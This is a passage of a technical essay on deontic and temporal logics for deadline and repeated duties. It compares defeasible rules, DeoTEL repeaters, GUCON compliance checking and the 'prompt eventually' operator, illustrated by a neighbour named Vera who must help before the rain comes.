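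The logic handles combinations of duties better than the 2004 deadline operator. If Vera ought someday to mend the roof and ought someday to drive her neighbour to hospital, and each act takes a single step, the logic implies that she ought to do both, in either order or at once. The combined formula with the 2004 operator required her to do both on the same day. Hughes and Royakkers also distinguish two readings of a duty to do one thing and then another. On the strict reading the second act must follow immediately, while on the looser one the agent can do other things in between. Vera needs the looser reading if she borrows a ladder on Monday and wants to choose when to mend the roof.

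Being in debt does not by itself limit how long she can wait. On h∞, I is true every day and Viol need not be true on any. A growing debt might put pressure on her, as yearly interest does on a borrower, but I can only be true or false. Hughes and Royakkers consider two axioms that would connect it with Viol. The axiom of *eventual repayment* is

[any] I → Viol

which means that an agent who will still be in debt whatever she does is in violation. They discuss a man who borrows from Peter to pay Paul. He is still in debt, but they see nothing obviously immoral in this if he eventually repays Peter, perhaps by borrowing from Paul again. He could repay every loan he takes out and never be free of debt. The axiom condemns him only if there is no way for him to get out of debt.

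Suppose Vera can clear her debt only by helping. Once the rain has ruined the house, she can no longer clear the debt, so under this axiom she is in violation on Friday night. With the shed, she can clear the debt on any day, so the axiom never applies and she may wait forever. The axiom has nearly the same effect as Broersen's obligation to keep help possible.

The axiom of *forbidden means* is the converse:

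Viol → [any] I

Under the second axiom, an agent in violation will remain in debt whatever she does. The axiom is meant to stop people from clearing their debts by forbidden means, such as robbing Peter, though borrowing from him may be acceptable. Each axiom has some appeal, but together they make every violation permanent, which Hughes and Royakkers call *unforgiveness*. If Vera is in violation, she can never get out of debt, by the second axiom. Since this remains true at every later moment, she is also in violation at each of those moments, by the first axiom. She could therefore do nothing to make up for a missed deadline.

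Under the definition, someone who can't get out of debt ought to do everything someday, including whistling, because she is in debt after every course of action. If the definition also required that some way out of debt exist, she would have no duties at all. Hughes and Royakkers find both results absurd and keep the simpler definition. For future work, they suggest evaluating infinite histories as wholes, which would restore the symmetry between bans and obligations. A history such as h∞ would then count as a failure, though still not on any particular day.

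### Duties that lapse and duties that persist

An obligation to do something before a deadline may or may not persist after the deadline passes. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) illustrate this with a bill and a wedding cake. A customer who misses a bill's due date still has to pay, but a baker who doesn't deliver the cake in time for the wedding has no reason to deliver it the next day.

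They classify deadlines by whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving something once or maintaining it throughout, whether it persists after the deadline, and whether it carries an explicit sanction. They rule out seven of the sixteen combinations as making no sense. Four of the remaining nine are obligations to achieve something.

| | Lapses at the deadline | Persists after it |
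|---|---|---|
| Explicit sanction | wedding cake (the customer need not pay) | bill, with a fine for lateness |
| No explicit sanction | guests due before dinner | bill, with no fine |

In *defeasible* logic, rules can have exceptions. The conclusion of a rule written with ⇒ stands unless a competing rule blocks it. A rule written with ⇝, called a *defeater*, can only block conclusions. Each statement has a date or an interval, and "max" is the last moment the model covers.

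Mending the roof before the rain is a kind of rescue, because afterwards there is nothing left to save. Now suppose Vera has also pledged on Monday to give $50 by Friday to a fund for repairing roofs in her street. Late money still repairs roofs. Number the days from Monday, and let the Friday-night rain count as day 6. Adapting the templates of Governatori and colleagues, we can write the rescue as follows:

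- start: hole:1, rain:6 ⇒ OBL mend:[1, 6]
- end: OBL mend:t, mend:t ⇝ ¬OBL mend:[t+1, max]
- breach: rain:6, OBL mend:6 ⇒ viol(roof):6

The donation has a longer interval and an extra rule for the sanction:

- start: pledge:1 ⇒ OBL give:[1, max]
- end: OBL give:t, give:t ⇝ ¬OBL give:[t+1, max]
- breach: pledge:1, OBL give:6 ⇒ viol(gift):6
- sanction: viol(gift):t ⇒ OBL extra:[t, max]

If Vera mends the roof on Wednesday, the second rule blocks the duty from Thursday and there is no breach. If she never mends it, the breach occurs on day 6, and from day 7 she has no duty to mend it. If she gives the $50 on day 8, she has been in breach since day 6, her duty to give ends after day 8, and she still owes the extra payment. Both sets let her choose any day up to Friday and identify the day a breach occurs.

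The rain has to come on day 6 because of how the templates time cancellation and breach. In the wedding example, delivery cancels the baker's duty only from the next moment, but the breach rule applies if the duty is in force at the moment of the wedding. If time runs in days, a cake delivered on the wedding day is therefore late. Likewise, if the rain came on day 5, Vera would be in breach on h₅ even though she mended the roof in time. The original end rule is also flawed because it blocks the duty for only one moment. Read literally, it makes a bill paid on day 20 due again on day 22. The version above, which blocks the duty from the next day to the end, comes from a companion paper, *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, by Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007).

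That paper applies the typology to Hulstijn's contract for a berth in a marina. He has to pay within ten weekdays of receiving the invoice, and the duty persists if he doesn't. Most of the obligations have explicit sanctions, and no obligation to achieve something lapses at its deadline. This is only one contract, but a marina will generally want its money even if it comes late. Many duties to help are more like the wedding cake, because the need behind them can end or become impossible to meet. The logic doesn't determine which sort a duty is. As Governatori and colleagues note, this depends on conventions about the deadline's purpose, and somebody has to write it into the rules.

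A duty that persists after its deadline has no further deadline. The breach rule for the donation applies only to day 6, so if Vera never gives, she commits one violation on that day. Afterwards she has an obligation to give eventually, which she can put off forever without another breach. She can put off the extra payment in the same way. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce their sanctions, which leads to a "cascade" of obligations.

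### Making up for a missed deadline

Sanctions are only one possible consequence of a breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fines for late library books, apologies, compensation and damage control as things people owe because they did not do what they first ought to have done. For a duty to help, compensation makes more sense than a fine, since punishing Vera would not give her neighbour a dry place to sleep. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), which discusses how to express norms in linear-time logic, treats *compensatory obligations* as a separate class.

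Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, give compensation its own deadline. In their example, a customer should collect a parcel at the door between three and five days after ordering it. If he misses the delivery, he has to collect the parcel from a post station within seven days of receiving a notice. Someone who gets the notice on day 5 and collects on day 18 is in violation on day 12. The operator that joins the two duties, written here as ▷, starts the clock for the second at the moment when the agent violates the first. For Vera we could write

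O[1, 5](mend) ▷ O[0, 3](shelter)

She ought to mend the roof between Monday (day 1) and Friday (day 5). If she doesn't, she ought to give her neighbour shelter within the next three days, by day 8.

The second duty begins only when the first has failed, so Vera can't choose on Monday to offer a bed and leave the roof alone. But if she does nothing until Friday night and then offers the bed, she has satisfied the norm as a whole, and if she doesn't offer it, the logic dates the violation of the whole norm to day 8. The ruined house then counts only as the event that started the second deadline. Kharraz and colleagues suggest adding an index to show whether the agent fulfilled a norm in the best or second-best way.

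Weighing sanctions against goals carries a similar risk. Alechina, Dastani and Logan study whether agents can reach a given goal without incurring a specified number of sanctions. An agent that plans this way may decide that it can miss one deadline, which is more acceptable when a parking fine is at stake than when a neighbour's house is.

Compensation also requires an original duty that can be violated on a definite day. Kharraz and colleagues place the violation of an obligation on the last day of its interval, but the interval of an obligation to help eventually has no last day. If Vera had such an obligation to mend her neighbour's shed and never did it, any compensation she owed would therefore never come due.

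### Help given before the duty arose

Suppose Vera voluntarily gives $50 to the roof fund on Monday, and on Wednesday the households in the street agree that each of them will give $50 by Friday. Under the rules of Governatori and colleagues, who do not discuss such a case, she is in breach after Friday unless she gives again, though most of her neighbours would say she has already paid. The end rule applies only if the duty is in force when the act occurs. On Monday there was no duty for her gift to end, and nothing blocks the duty when it begins on Wednesday.

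If Vera replaced the roof's loose tiles in spring, there is no hole and the start rule never applies. Early help therefore counts under these rules when it prevents the need that would have created the duty, but not when it is only an early instalment. Early instalments do count in Mellema and Dignum's system, which compares the number of acts with the number of deadlines passed. In Broersen and Brunel's semantics, the answer is open. Any ideal history that shares Vera's past as of Wednesday also contains Monday's gift, so a model can, but need not, treat histories without a second gift as ideal.

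One could add a defeater to the rules for the donation, so that an earlier gift blocks the new duty. The defeater would need a limit on how old the gift can be, or a gift from twenty years ago would excuse Vera from every later collection. It would also need a count, so that one gift could not cancel several pledges.

A defeater of this sort would be wrong for rescues. Saving one life in the morning does not excuse Hooker's rescuer from saving another in the afternoon. Earlier help seems relevant only where the helper is permitted to pass over some occasions, as with Portmore's ponds, where someone who has already pulled out many children has a better case for walking past the next child. We could add the defeater only for donations, but Vera would still not know how many earlier gifts are enough.

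## Deadline duties that a computer can run: DeoTEL and GUCON

The rules for the roof and the donation belong to temporal defeasible logic. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues point out in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (2025) that nobody has yet implemented a theorem prover for this logic. They designed their own logic, DeoTEL, so that existing software can work out what follows from a set of norms. GUCON is an older system, to which its designers added deadlines in 2025. It works from stored records instead and reports which duties people have fulfilled, have missed or still have to fulfil.

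DeoTEL is a form of *answer set programming*, in which one states a problem as a set of rules and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and contains only what the rules support. In DeoTEL, it describes a whole history, moment by moment. A rule can rely on a lack of evidence, as in "the shop is open unless something shows that it is closed". The lack of evidence for p, written "not p" here, is weaker than ∼p, which means that p is definitely false.

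### A rule that renews itself

DeoTEL carries duties from one day to the next with a device called a *repeater*. A repeater Rep[S](α) is a proposition that contains a formula α and a set S of stopping conditions. It obeys two rules:

- If Rep[S](α) is true today, then α is true today.
- If Rep[S](α) is true today, no condition in S is true today, and nothing cancels the repeater tomorrow, then Rep[S](α) is true tomorrow.

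In Broersen and Brunel's logic, the definition of an ideal history carries unmet duties forward, whereas in DeoTEL whoever writes the norms adds a repeater wherever a duty should last.

The simpler use is for obligations to keep something true. Suppose that anyone who tests positive for a virus ought to stay in quarantine until a negative test. The repeater then contains O quarantine and stops at the negative test. It produces a fresh obligation every day, even after the person has broken quarantine once. An obligation to achieve l by the deadline δ needs a more complicated formula:

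Rep[δ, l]((δ ∨ l) → O l)

In Vera's case, l is "help", δ is "Friday", and the repeater starts on Monday. While the repeater is in force, Vera ought to help today if today is Friday or if she helps today. The table shows three of the six histories. "Pending" means that the repeater is in force but the program derives no obligation to help that day.

| Day | h₂ (helps on Tuesday) | h₅ (helps on Friday) | h₆ (never helps) |
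|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | pending | pending | pending |
| Tuesday | O help, fulfilled | pending | pending |
| Wednesday | no duty | pending | pending |
| Thursday | no duty | pending | pending |
| Friday | no duty | O help, fulfilled | O help, violated |
| Saturday | no duty | no duty | no duty |

In each history O help appears exactly once, either on the day Vera helps or, if she has not helped by then, on Friday. Soldà and colleagues want each duty to produce a single fulfilment or a single violation. Vera's timing is very close to free, because she has no obligation to violate on an idle day before Friday. If the rain is due on Monday night, δ is true on Monday, and O help appears that day. Under Rong and Ding's formula with four "next" operators, Vera also had no obligation to help until the last day, but her help on Tuesday fulfilled nothing, whereas here it fulfils the duty.

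The obligation on Tuesday is odd, though, because it depends on what Vera does that day. It exists on h₂, where she helps, but not on h₃, where she doesn't, so it cannot give her a reason to prefer one history to the other. On Tuesday morning she can instead consult the repeater, which shows that she still has a duty to discharge. The repeater also prevents the defect of the 2004 operator, which made Vera's whistling obligatory. In DeoTEL an act fulfils a duty only if the duty was already pending or begins that day.

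A violation is O help together with ∼help, so for the program to derive one on Friday, the history must include the fact that Vera did not help. The program derives no violation if the history only lacks a record of help. The obvious remedy is to add a rule that help did not take place unless there is evidence of it. This is reasonable for a roof, which anyone can inspect, but less so for anonymous help.

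The repeater stops after Friday, so a missed duty lapses, as it did for the wedding cake. Removing δ from the stopping set would keep the duty pending until Vera helped, however late. Alternatively, the violation can start another obligation with its own deadline. In one of the paper's examples, anyone who breaks quarantine has to pay a fine by the end of the month.

### Leave to wait, in so many words

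DeoTEL distinguishes explicit permission from the lack of a prohibition. A sign that allows parking gives a driver explicit permission, while the absence of a sign against parking means only that there is no prohibition. The freedom to wait shown in the table is the weaker kind, a lack of prohibition, because the program derives no obligation on the idle days.

Suppose the neighbour explicitly tells Vera that she need not come on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. In DeoTEL an explicit permission not to help is the same as ∼O help. If Vera nevertheless comes on Tuesday, the repeater produces O help, which contradicts the permission, and h₂ is no longer an answer set. So once somebody has explicitly said that she may wait, she cannot help early without a contradiction. Soldà and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the contradiction follows from their definitions.

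They do offer a *defeasible* version of the obligation, in which an explicit permission not to help overrides O help. With this version h₂ is consistent again, and the repeater still stops when Vera helps. But the program no longer derives O help on Tuesday, so it does not record her help as a fulfilment. A permission for Friday alone causes a different problem. If Vera idles from Monday to Thursday and then falls ill, and her illness permits her to stay at home on Friday, there is no violation, although she could have helped on any of the four earlier days.

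### When the deadline stays away

The definition can also be applied to the shed when the deadline is rain and it never falls. On h∞, where Vera never helps, neither δ nor l is ever true, so the repeater never stops and the condition for O help is never met. The program derives neither an obligation to help on any day nor a violation, so Vera may wait for ever. This is an inference from the definition, as the paper does not work through such a case.

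DeoTEL allows finite histories as well as infinite ones. The last day of a finite history, like any other day, produces O help only if δ or l is true on it. The formula F help, by contrast, fails when a finite history ends without help.

The duty is not quite as empty as the void obligations of 2004, which required Vera to refuse help as much as to give it. In DeoTEL, Vera has a repeater for helping and none for refusing. Anyone who examines the history can therefore see that she still has to help, but cannot find a day on which she violated the duty.

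Deadlines that may never arrive are also one reason why Soldà and colleagues use repeaters. They considered building temporal obligations from "until" and the related operator "release", but rejected both for such deadlines. A norm built with "until" would assert that the deadline will come. "Release" does not require the deadline to come, so the objection to it is less obvious. Perhaps the trouble is that the solver may then make the deadline, such as a negative test, true on some day merely to end the obligation.

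### One debt, many deadlines

Another option is to put the whole temporal condition inside the obligation, as an earlier system for answer set programming does. Someone who ought to pay by January is then obliged that "payment comes no later than January". Soldà and colleagues object that this content implies payment by February, by March and by every later date. If obligations extend to whatever follows from their content, the debtor has all these obligations too. Paying in January would fulfil many duties that nobody imposed, and never paying would violate many, so one could not count the debtor's fulfilled or violated obligations.

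The same would happen to Vera if she ought to help by Wednesday. If she stayed idle, she would miss one deadline on Wednesday, another on Thursday, and so on, although the neighbour asked for only one thing. The 2004 operator did not have this problem, because under it a duty to help by Wednesday did not imply a duty to help by Friday. With repeaters, each deadline needs its own proposition, and DeoTEL derives no further deadlines from it. Soldà and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what one can infer about temporal obligations, but they prefer that limit to violations of norms that nobody stated.

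However, repeaters can undercount duties. A repeater is a single proposition, either true or false, so starting it twice has the same effect as starting it once. In the paper's example of the fine, someone who breaks quarantine on three days before paying has only one pending duty to pay, and one payment ends it. Similarly, if two neighbours both need help by Friday and the program uses the word "help" for both, a single act discharges both duties. Naming the acts separately fixes this.

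A duty to do one of several things raises a more basic difficulty. In DeoTEL, O(p ∨ q) is equivalent to O p ∨ O q. Soldà and colleagues welcome this because it makes the puzzle about posting or burning a letter harmless. An obligation to post or burn the letter means only that one of the two is obligatory, which is true if posting it is obligatory.

For Vera the equivalence removes the choice of day. "She ought to help on Monday or on Tuesday" becomes "she ought to help on Monday, or she ought to help on Tuesday". The obligation also passes through the temporal operators in this way, so that

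O F help is equivalent to F O help

So far, the first formula has let Vera choose the day. Under this equivalence, it means that a day will come on which she ought to help. A solver given only this formula will produce some answer sets with O help on Monday, others with O help on Tuesday, and so on, and in each set Vera must help on that particular day. The repeater avoids this because it never places a choice of days inside O.

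DeoTEL inherited the equivalence from DELX, a logic without time by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre. A talk at LPNMR (2026), a logic programming conference, treats the equivalence as a defect and presents MDEL, a new logic in which a duty to do p or q does not split in two. MDEL agrees with DELX when obligations concern only simple statements and their negations. It extends the logic without time, so it could express a duty to help one neighbour or another, but expressing a choice of day would still require something like a repeater.

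### Cancelled duties and the last day

The second rule for repeaters allows cancellation. In the paper's example, the end of a lockdown cancels both the duty to stay in quarantine and the duty to report it. For the roof, an added rule could make Vera's repeater false once somebody else mends the hole. If the cousin does so on Wednesday, Tuesday's repeater does not carry over. The program then derives neither a fulfilment nor a violation, a result the earlier deadline operators could not produce. The same kind of rule would cover a neighbour who dies in an accident before the deadline.

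Someone has to decide which events cancel a duty, and the logic allows any rule. If being busy on Tuesday counted as a cancellation, it would end Vera's duty for good. Most people would think it excused her only for Tuesday, when she doesn't need an excuse anyway.

Leaving a duty until its last day can also produce a conflict. Soldà and colleagues adapt Chisholm's puzzle to the pandemic. A person who tests positive while in quarantine ought to report the quarantine before testing negative, but a person who is breaking quarantine must not report being in it. Reporting on the first day causes no conflict, but someone who waits and is breaking quarantine when the deadline arrives both ought to report and ought not to.

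Suppose Vera's neighbour is frail, so Vera must not visit with a cold. If she has a cold on Wednesday and stays at home, there is no conflict, because the program derives only the obligation to stay away. If she has waited until Friday and has a cold then, O help and O ∼help are both true, so she faces a conflict. Under the definition, her freedom to wait therefore prevents conflicts only on the days before the last.

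Unlike standard deontic logic, DELX and DeoTEL accept such a pair of obligations if the agent violates one of the two. Cabalar and colleagues motivate this with two rules: there must be no fence, and any fence must be white. Someone who builds a fence has broken the first rule but still ought to have a white one, which the first rule also forbids. In Vera's case, the solver rejects any history that leaves open whether she helps on Friday. Whether or not she helps, she violates one obligation and fulfils the other, and the program does not determine which one she should violate.

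### What it costs to run

Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the theory. For a restricted class of programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, and one can translate these programs into ordinary linear-time logic. Rules in this class may not draw conclusions about an earlier moment from a later one or have an "or" in their conclusions, and statements may not support one another in a circle. According to Soldà and colleagues, the class covers all the examples in their paper.

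They also show how to rewrite any DeoTEL theory as a program for existing solvers, but they left the implementation for later, planning to use Potassco's *telingo*, a solver for answer set programs with temporal formulas. The closest running tool is Cabalar and Moar's deolingo, which translates DELX theories into ordinary answer set programs. It has an option to send deontic programs to telingo for temporal reasoning, although the thesis *Deolingo*, which accompanied the first public release, treats this connection as exploratory. A user could presumably write the two rules of a repeater by hand, since neither needs special features.

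### GUCON and the duty with no date

A program that checks real records must reach a verdict on unfinished duties, including those without a deadline. GUCON is a framework for *usage control*, which concerns what people must, may and must not do with data once they have access to it. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) adds start times and deadlines to GUCON's obligations. The records form a *knowledge graph*, a collection of short statements such as "Dr Smith signs the report", and each recorded act is stored with the time it took place. A rule consists of a condition, which the program looks up in the graph, and an obligation for whoever meets it.

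Their example is a hospital patient called Alice, who has three duties around her:

- Dr Smith must share a treatment plan with Alice after the laboratory results are ready. This duty has a start but no deadline.
- Alice must sign her discharge form before the scheduled end of her stay. This duty has a deadline but no start.
- Dr Smith must sign the diagnostic report within 12 hours of Alice's discharge. This duty has both.

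Either time may be undefined, but not both. The program represents a missing start as −∞ and a missing deadline as ∞. At any time t, the program assigns states to each obligation whose condition holds. The obligation is *active* from its start to its deadline and *expired* afterwards. It is *fulfilled* if the act took place between the two times. If the act has not taken place, the obligation is *not satisfied* before the deadline and *violated* after it.

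When a deadline is missing, t can never be later than ∞. As Akaichi and colleagues point out, such an obligation never expires, and nobody can violate it. The definitions give these results for Vera's duty from Monday.

| When the program checks | Deadline on Friday | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, no help so far | active, not satisfied | active, not satisfied |
| Saturday, no help so far | expired, violated | active, not satisfied |
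| ten years later, no help so far | expired, violated | active, not satisfied |
| Saturday, after help on Tuesday | expired, fulfilled | active, fulfilled |

The program classifies a set of records as *compliant* if it contains no expired obligation that somebody has violated. So if Dr Smith never shares the treatment plan, that duty will never make the hospital's records non-compliant. The case is like that of Broersen's smoker. The report still lists the duty as not satisfied, much as Hughes and Royakkers would record a debt. Since the records include the start time, a manager could calculate how long Alice, the cancer patient, has been waiting for the plan, but GUCON attaches no consequence to the length of the wait.

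Vera needs to help only once to fulfill a duty without a deadline. The last entry in the table shows the duty as still active after she has helped, but "active" refers only to the period in which the obligation applies. Her help on Tuesday keeps the duty fulfilled at every later check.

If a duty has no start time, any earlier act falls within its period, so help given before the duty arose counts toward it. Vera gave $50 to the roof fund two days before the street agreed on its collection. Without a start time, her gift counts toward the new duty, and so would a gift from twenty years ago. If the duty starts on Wednesday, neither gift counts.

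The definition and the published algorithm treat late help differently. Under the definition, an obligation is violated after its deadline only if the records contain no performance at all, so help on Saturday would remove the violation without fulfilling the duty. The algorithm counts an act after the deadline as a violation. This seems right for the neighbour's roof, since the rain has already come in, but a record that distinguished late help from no help would be better than either approach.

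In GUCON, a violation can also disappear because of what someone else does. Suppose the condition of Vera's duty includes "nobody else has mended the roof". If the cousin mends it on Wednesday, the condition fails and the duty ends, as with a cancellation in DeoTEL. But if Vera misses the Friday deadline and the cousin mends the roof on Saturday, the condition also fails, and a check on Sunday shows no violation. DeoTEL would keep the violation in Friday's part of the history, while in GUCON one would have to rerun the check for Friday night to find it.

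Akaichi and colleagues built a prototype in Java and drew up ten test cases for the hospital. One covers an unshared treatment plan, and its expected result is "active, not satisfied". To measure speed, they used synthetic medical records for 100 patients with 372 admissions. The running time grew roughly in line with the number of rules, which ranged from 5 to 21, and with the size of the graph, which went up to a million statements. All the rules in the speed tests had both a start and a deadline.

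GUCON checks records after the fact. Akaichi and colleagues also describe *preventive* enforcement, which withholds access to data until the user has done what they ought to. A hospital could refuse to open the next patient's results until Dr Smith has shared Alice's plan. She would still have no date to meet, but she could not put off sharing the plan and carry on with her other work. In Broersen's terms this is a temporal order obligation, like Vera's duty to help before her next holiday. It works better for Dr Smith than for Vera because a doctor can hardly avoid seeing another patient.

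## Helping again and again: repeated duties and limits on waiting

If Vera must mend the roof by Friday, her duty ends once she has mended it. A duty that continues after one act of help therefore has to recur. Logicians can write a recurring duty in several ways, which differ in how long she may wait between acts of help.

### Four formulas for a repeated duty

G F help requires Vera to help infinitely often, but no single delay violates it, however long. She could ignore her neighbours for ten years and then begin. She could also help on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. She would then help twelve times in the first ten years and not again until more than eleven years after she started, and the formula would still be true.

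G (need → F help) requires help only after a need has arisen, but it sets no limit on the wait either.

A *quota* divides time into fixed periods and requires an act in each. Dignum and colleagues already included periodic duties in their deontic logic of 1996, and legislators use quotas for the yearly payouts of some charitable funds. Let "first" be true on the first day of every 30-day period, and let F≤29 help mean, as before, that Vera helps today or within the next 29 days. The quota is then

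G (first → F≤29 help)

Leaving out "first" turns the quota into a *sliding limit*:

G F≤29 help

The sliding limit requires an act of help in every run of 30 days, whichever day the run starts on. Suppose Vera helps on day 1 and next on day 60. She meets the quota, because day 1 falls in the first period (days 1 to 30) and day 60 in the second (days 31 to 60). But she breaches the sliding limit on day 31, because she has not helped on any of the 30 days from day 2 to day 31.

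| Duty | Longest gap between two acts | Day of breach |
|---|---|---|
| G F help | no limit | none |
| G (need → F help) | no limit | none |
| quota, one act per 30-day period | 59 days | last day of a period without help |
| sliding limit of 30 days | 30 days | thirtieth idle day in a row |

Anyone who keeps within the sliding limit also meets the quota. A quota with a shorter period can replace the sliding limit, but it requires more acts. For example, one act per 15-day period keeps every gap below 30 days and requires at least 24 acts in 360 days, compared with 12 under the sliding limit.

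The sliding limit leaves Vera less freedom than the quota does. If she helps exactly twice in the first 60 days, the quota allows 900 pairs of dates (any day in the first period with any day in the second), and the sliding limit allows 465 of them. The sliding limit also discourages early help. If she first helps on day 1, she must help again by day 31, but if she waits until day 30, she has until day 60. Under the quota, she has until day 60 in both cases.

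Neither limit takes account of need. If the rain will ruin the house on the night of day 1, both still let her wait until day 30. We can put the limit into the response formula instead:

G (need → F≤k help)

This requires help within k days of every need. If the hole in the roof counts as a need on each day until somebody mends it, every day starts a new countdown, but the first countdown ends first, so the deadline does not move. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk discuss a similar case, in which people ought to leave a building within ten minutes of a fire alarm. They let the first application of the norm block later ones, because an alarm that keeps ringing should not give people more time to leave. Without some such arrangement, each reminder from the neighbour would extend Vera's deadline.

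One act can still meet several needs. If ten neighbours ask Vera for help in June and "help" stands for helping anybody, a single afternoon of help at the end of the month meets all ten needs when k is 30. This preserves the freedom that Hill describes. Giving each need its own label would remove that freedom, because Vera would have to help all ten neighbours and could choose only when to do so.

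### When a record can show a breach

A repeated duty, expressed by the response formula G (need → F help), has no moment of breach, just like a single "eventually", even though it offers more occasions for failure. A monitor that watches Vera can confirm that she has fulfilled F help once it sees her help, but it can confirm neither fulfilment nor breach of the response formula.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) contains a short proof that uses requests and acknowledgements. In Vera's case, any finite record of her conduct could be followed by need every day and no help, which would make the formula false, or by help every day, which would make it true. So no finite record can show whether the formula is true. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives "every request is eventually granted" as an example of a property for which every finite record is inconclusive.

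A limit changes this, as Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, show for a large class of formulas. Their rule concerns every "until" that has no time limit, and "eventually" is a special case of "until". If each of these lies under an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every breach. If each lies under an even number, it can detect every fulfilment. To apply the rule, we rewrite "always" as "not eventually not":

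- G (need → F help) becomes ¬F(need ∧ ¬F help)
- G (need → F≤5 help) becomes ¬F(need ∧ ¬F≤5 help)

In the upper formula, the outer F lies under one negation and the inner F under two, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect either breach or fulfilment. In the lower formula, the inner F has a limit and no longer counts, which leaves only the outer F under one negation, so a monitor can detect every breach. It still can't certify fulfilment, which is the right result for a duty that outlasts one act, because Vera may ignore the next need even after fifty years of helping reliably.

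### A limit that nobody names

All of this requires a value for k, and nobody has given Vera one. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with programs. In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe that designers who write F often mean F≤k for some unknown k. The right k may depend on a system that hasn't been built yet, or it may change when the system does. The paper therefore introduces an operator, "prompt eventually" (written Fₚ here), which requires that there be some limit on waiting but doesn't specify it.

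The definition has two parts:

- On day i of a history, with limit k, Fₚ help is true when Vera helps on some day j with i ≤ j ≤ i + k.
- A system satisfies a formula when there is a single k with which the formula is true on every history the system can produce.

A program's system is everything the program could do, and we can take Vera's to be her policy, meaning what she would do in each situation that might arise. G (need → Fₚ help) then requires a single number k such that, in every history, help comes within k days of every need. Vera cannot choose a different k to suit each need as it arises.

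The idea comes from program verification, where researchers still work on it, for example in *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* (Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadi and colleagues). None of this work concerns moral duties, so applying it to beneficence is an inference.

To see what the operator adds, suppose that Vera answers every need but takes a day longer each time.

| Need | Arises on day | Vera helps on day | Wait in days |
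|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| n | n(n+1)/2 | n(n+3)/2 | n |

G (need → F help) is true on this history because every wait ends. G (need → Fₚ help) is false because, for any limit of k days, need number k + 1 goes unmet for longer than k days. By the end of the first year, a neighbour who asks for help waits 26 days, and later waits are even longer.

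Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, use the same pattern for two processes, l and r, that share a processor in the order l r l l r l l l r and so on. The schedule is fair by the usual standard because neither process waits for ever, but r waits longer every time. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, imagine a lift whose response time grows from one call to the next, and call it "utterly unsatisfactory". They also see an advantage in leaving the limit unnamed, because the requirement then does not depend on how finely one divides time. For example, if Vera's waits have a limit in days, they also have one in hours.

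### One act, many histories

For a single act on a single history, the prompt operator Fₚ adds nothing to F, because if the act ever happens, the time it took can serve as the limit k. If Vera first helps on day 400, then both F help and Fₚ help are true on day 1, with k = 399.

Kupferman and colleagues infer that promptness "plays no role in the context of a single computation". This is correct for one act but not for repeated ones, since the table describes a single history on which the plain response formula is true and the prompt one is false. Chatterjee and Henzinger say more accurately that requiring an unknown limit makes no difference when something good has to happen once, but makes the duty strictly stronger when it has to happen again and again.

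Promptness can matter even for one act if we consider many histories together. Suppose we remove h∞, the history on which Vera never helps, from the shed example, as the fairness assumption for the bank's loans would. She helps on every remaining history, so F help is true on all of them. But for every k there is a history on which she takes longer than k days, so her policy does not satisfy Fₚ help. The prompt operator therefore rules out a policy of unlimited delay that the fairness assumption would allow.

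However, it does not give Vera's neighbour a day on which to complain. Any finite record has a longest wait so far, and a larger k is always compatible with it. If the neighbour has waited 26 days, Vera can say that her limit is 30, and after 40 days she can say that it is 50. Alur and Henzinger state the general point in terms of safety and liveness. For each fixed k, the schedules that keep within k form a safety property, so a finite record can reveal a breach. The schedules that keep within some k or other form a liveness property, because every finite record can be continued into such a schedule. Vera's duty would thus have definite content but no definite moment of breach, and it fails the test of endless postponement, as O F help did.

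### Finite memory, coins and a borrowed ladder

Growing waits are harder to produce than the table suggests. Alur and Henzinger note that every fair scheduler with finitely many states has a limit on waiting. Suppose Vera follows a rule that uses finitely many states of mind and is sure to answer every need, whatever else happens. Then no wait can last more days than she has states. If one did, she would be in the same state twice without having helped in between. The events of those days could then repeat forever and she would never help, which contradicts the assumption that her rule answers every need. To make each wait longer than the last, she would have to remember larger and larger numbers.

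For such a helper, the prompt formula requires no more than the plain one. That makes it easy to satisfy, but the limit may be too long to be useful. Kupferman and colleagues give the example of a counter with n binary digits, which has to reach 2ⁿ − 1. If Vera added one each day to a counter with 20 binary digits and helped when it was full, her neighbour's wait would have a limit, but it would be more than 2,800 years.

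Other people fail the prompt formula although they are good neighbours. Alur and Henzinger mention that their notion does not cover schedulers that decide at random. Suppose Vera tosses a coin every morning and helps if it comes up heads. On average she helps every other day. But on an endless history, with probability 1, for every k there will be a run of more than k idle days, so there is no limit on how long she goes without helping. Most neighbours would still prefer her to someone who always helps within a million days. They care about how long they are likely to wait, and none of these formulas can express that.

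Someone else can also make Vera's waits grow. Chatterjee and Henzinger describe a game in which an opponent delays the player one step longer each round. The player can meet the ordinary condition for winning but cannot keep the delays within any limit. Vera is in the same position if the neighbour's cousin lends her the ladder each time but keeps her waiting a day longer than before. She eventually helps with every roof, but she fails the prompt formula because her waits have no upper limit.

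Kupferman and colleagues also consider guarantees that depend on an assumption about the surroundings, with one limit for the assumption and another for the guarantee. This technique would avoid blaming Vera, because she would have to limit her own waits only if the cousin's delays were limited. If he never takes more than a week, for example, there must be some number of days within which she always helps.

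### Who chooses the limit?

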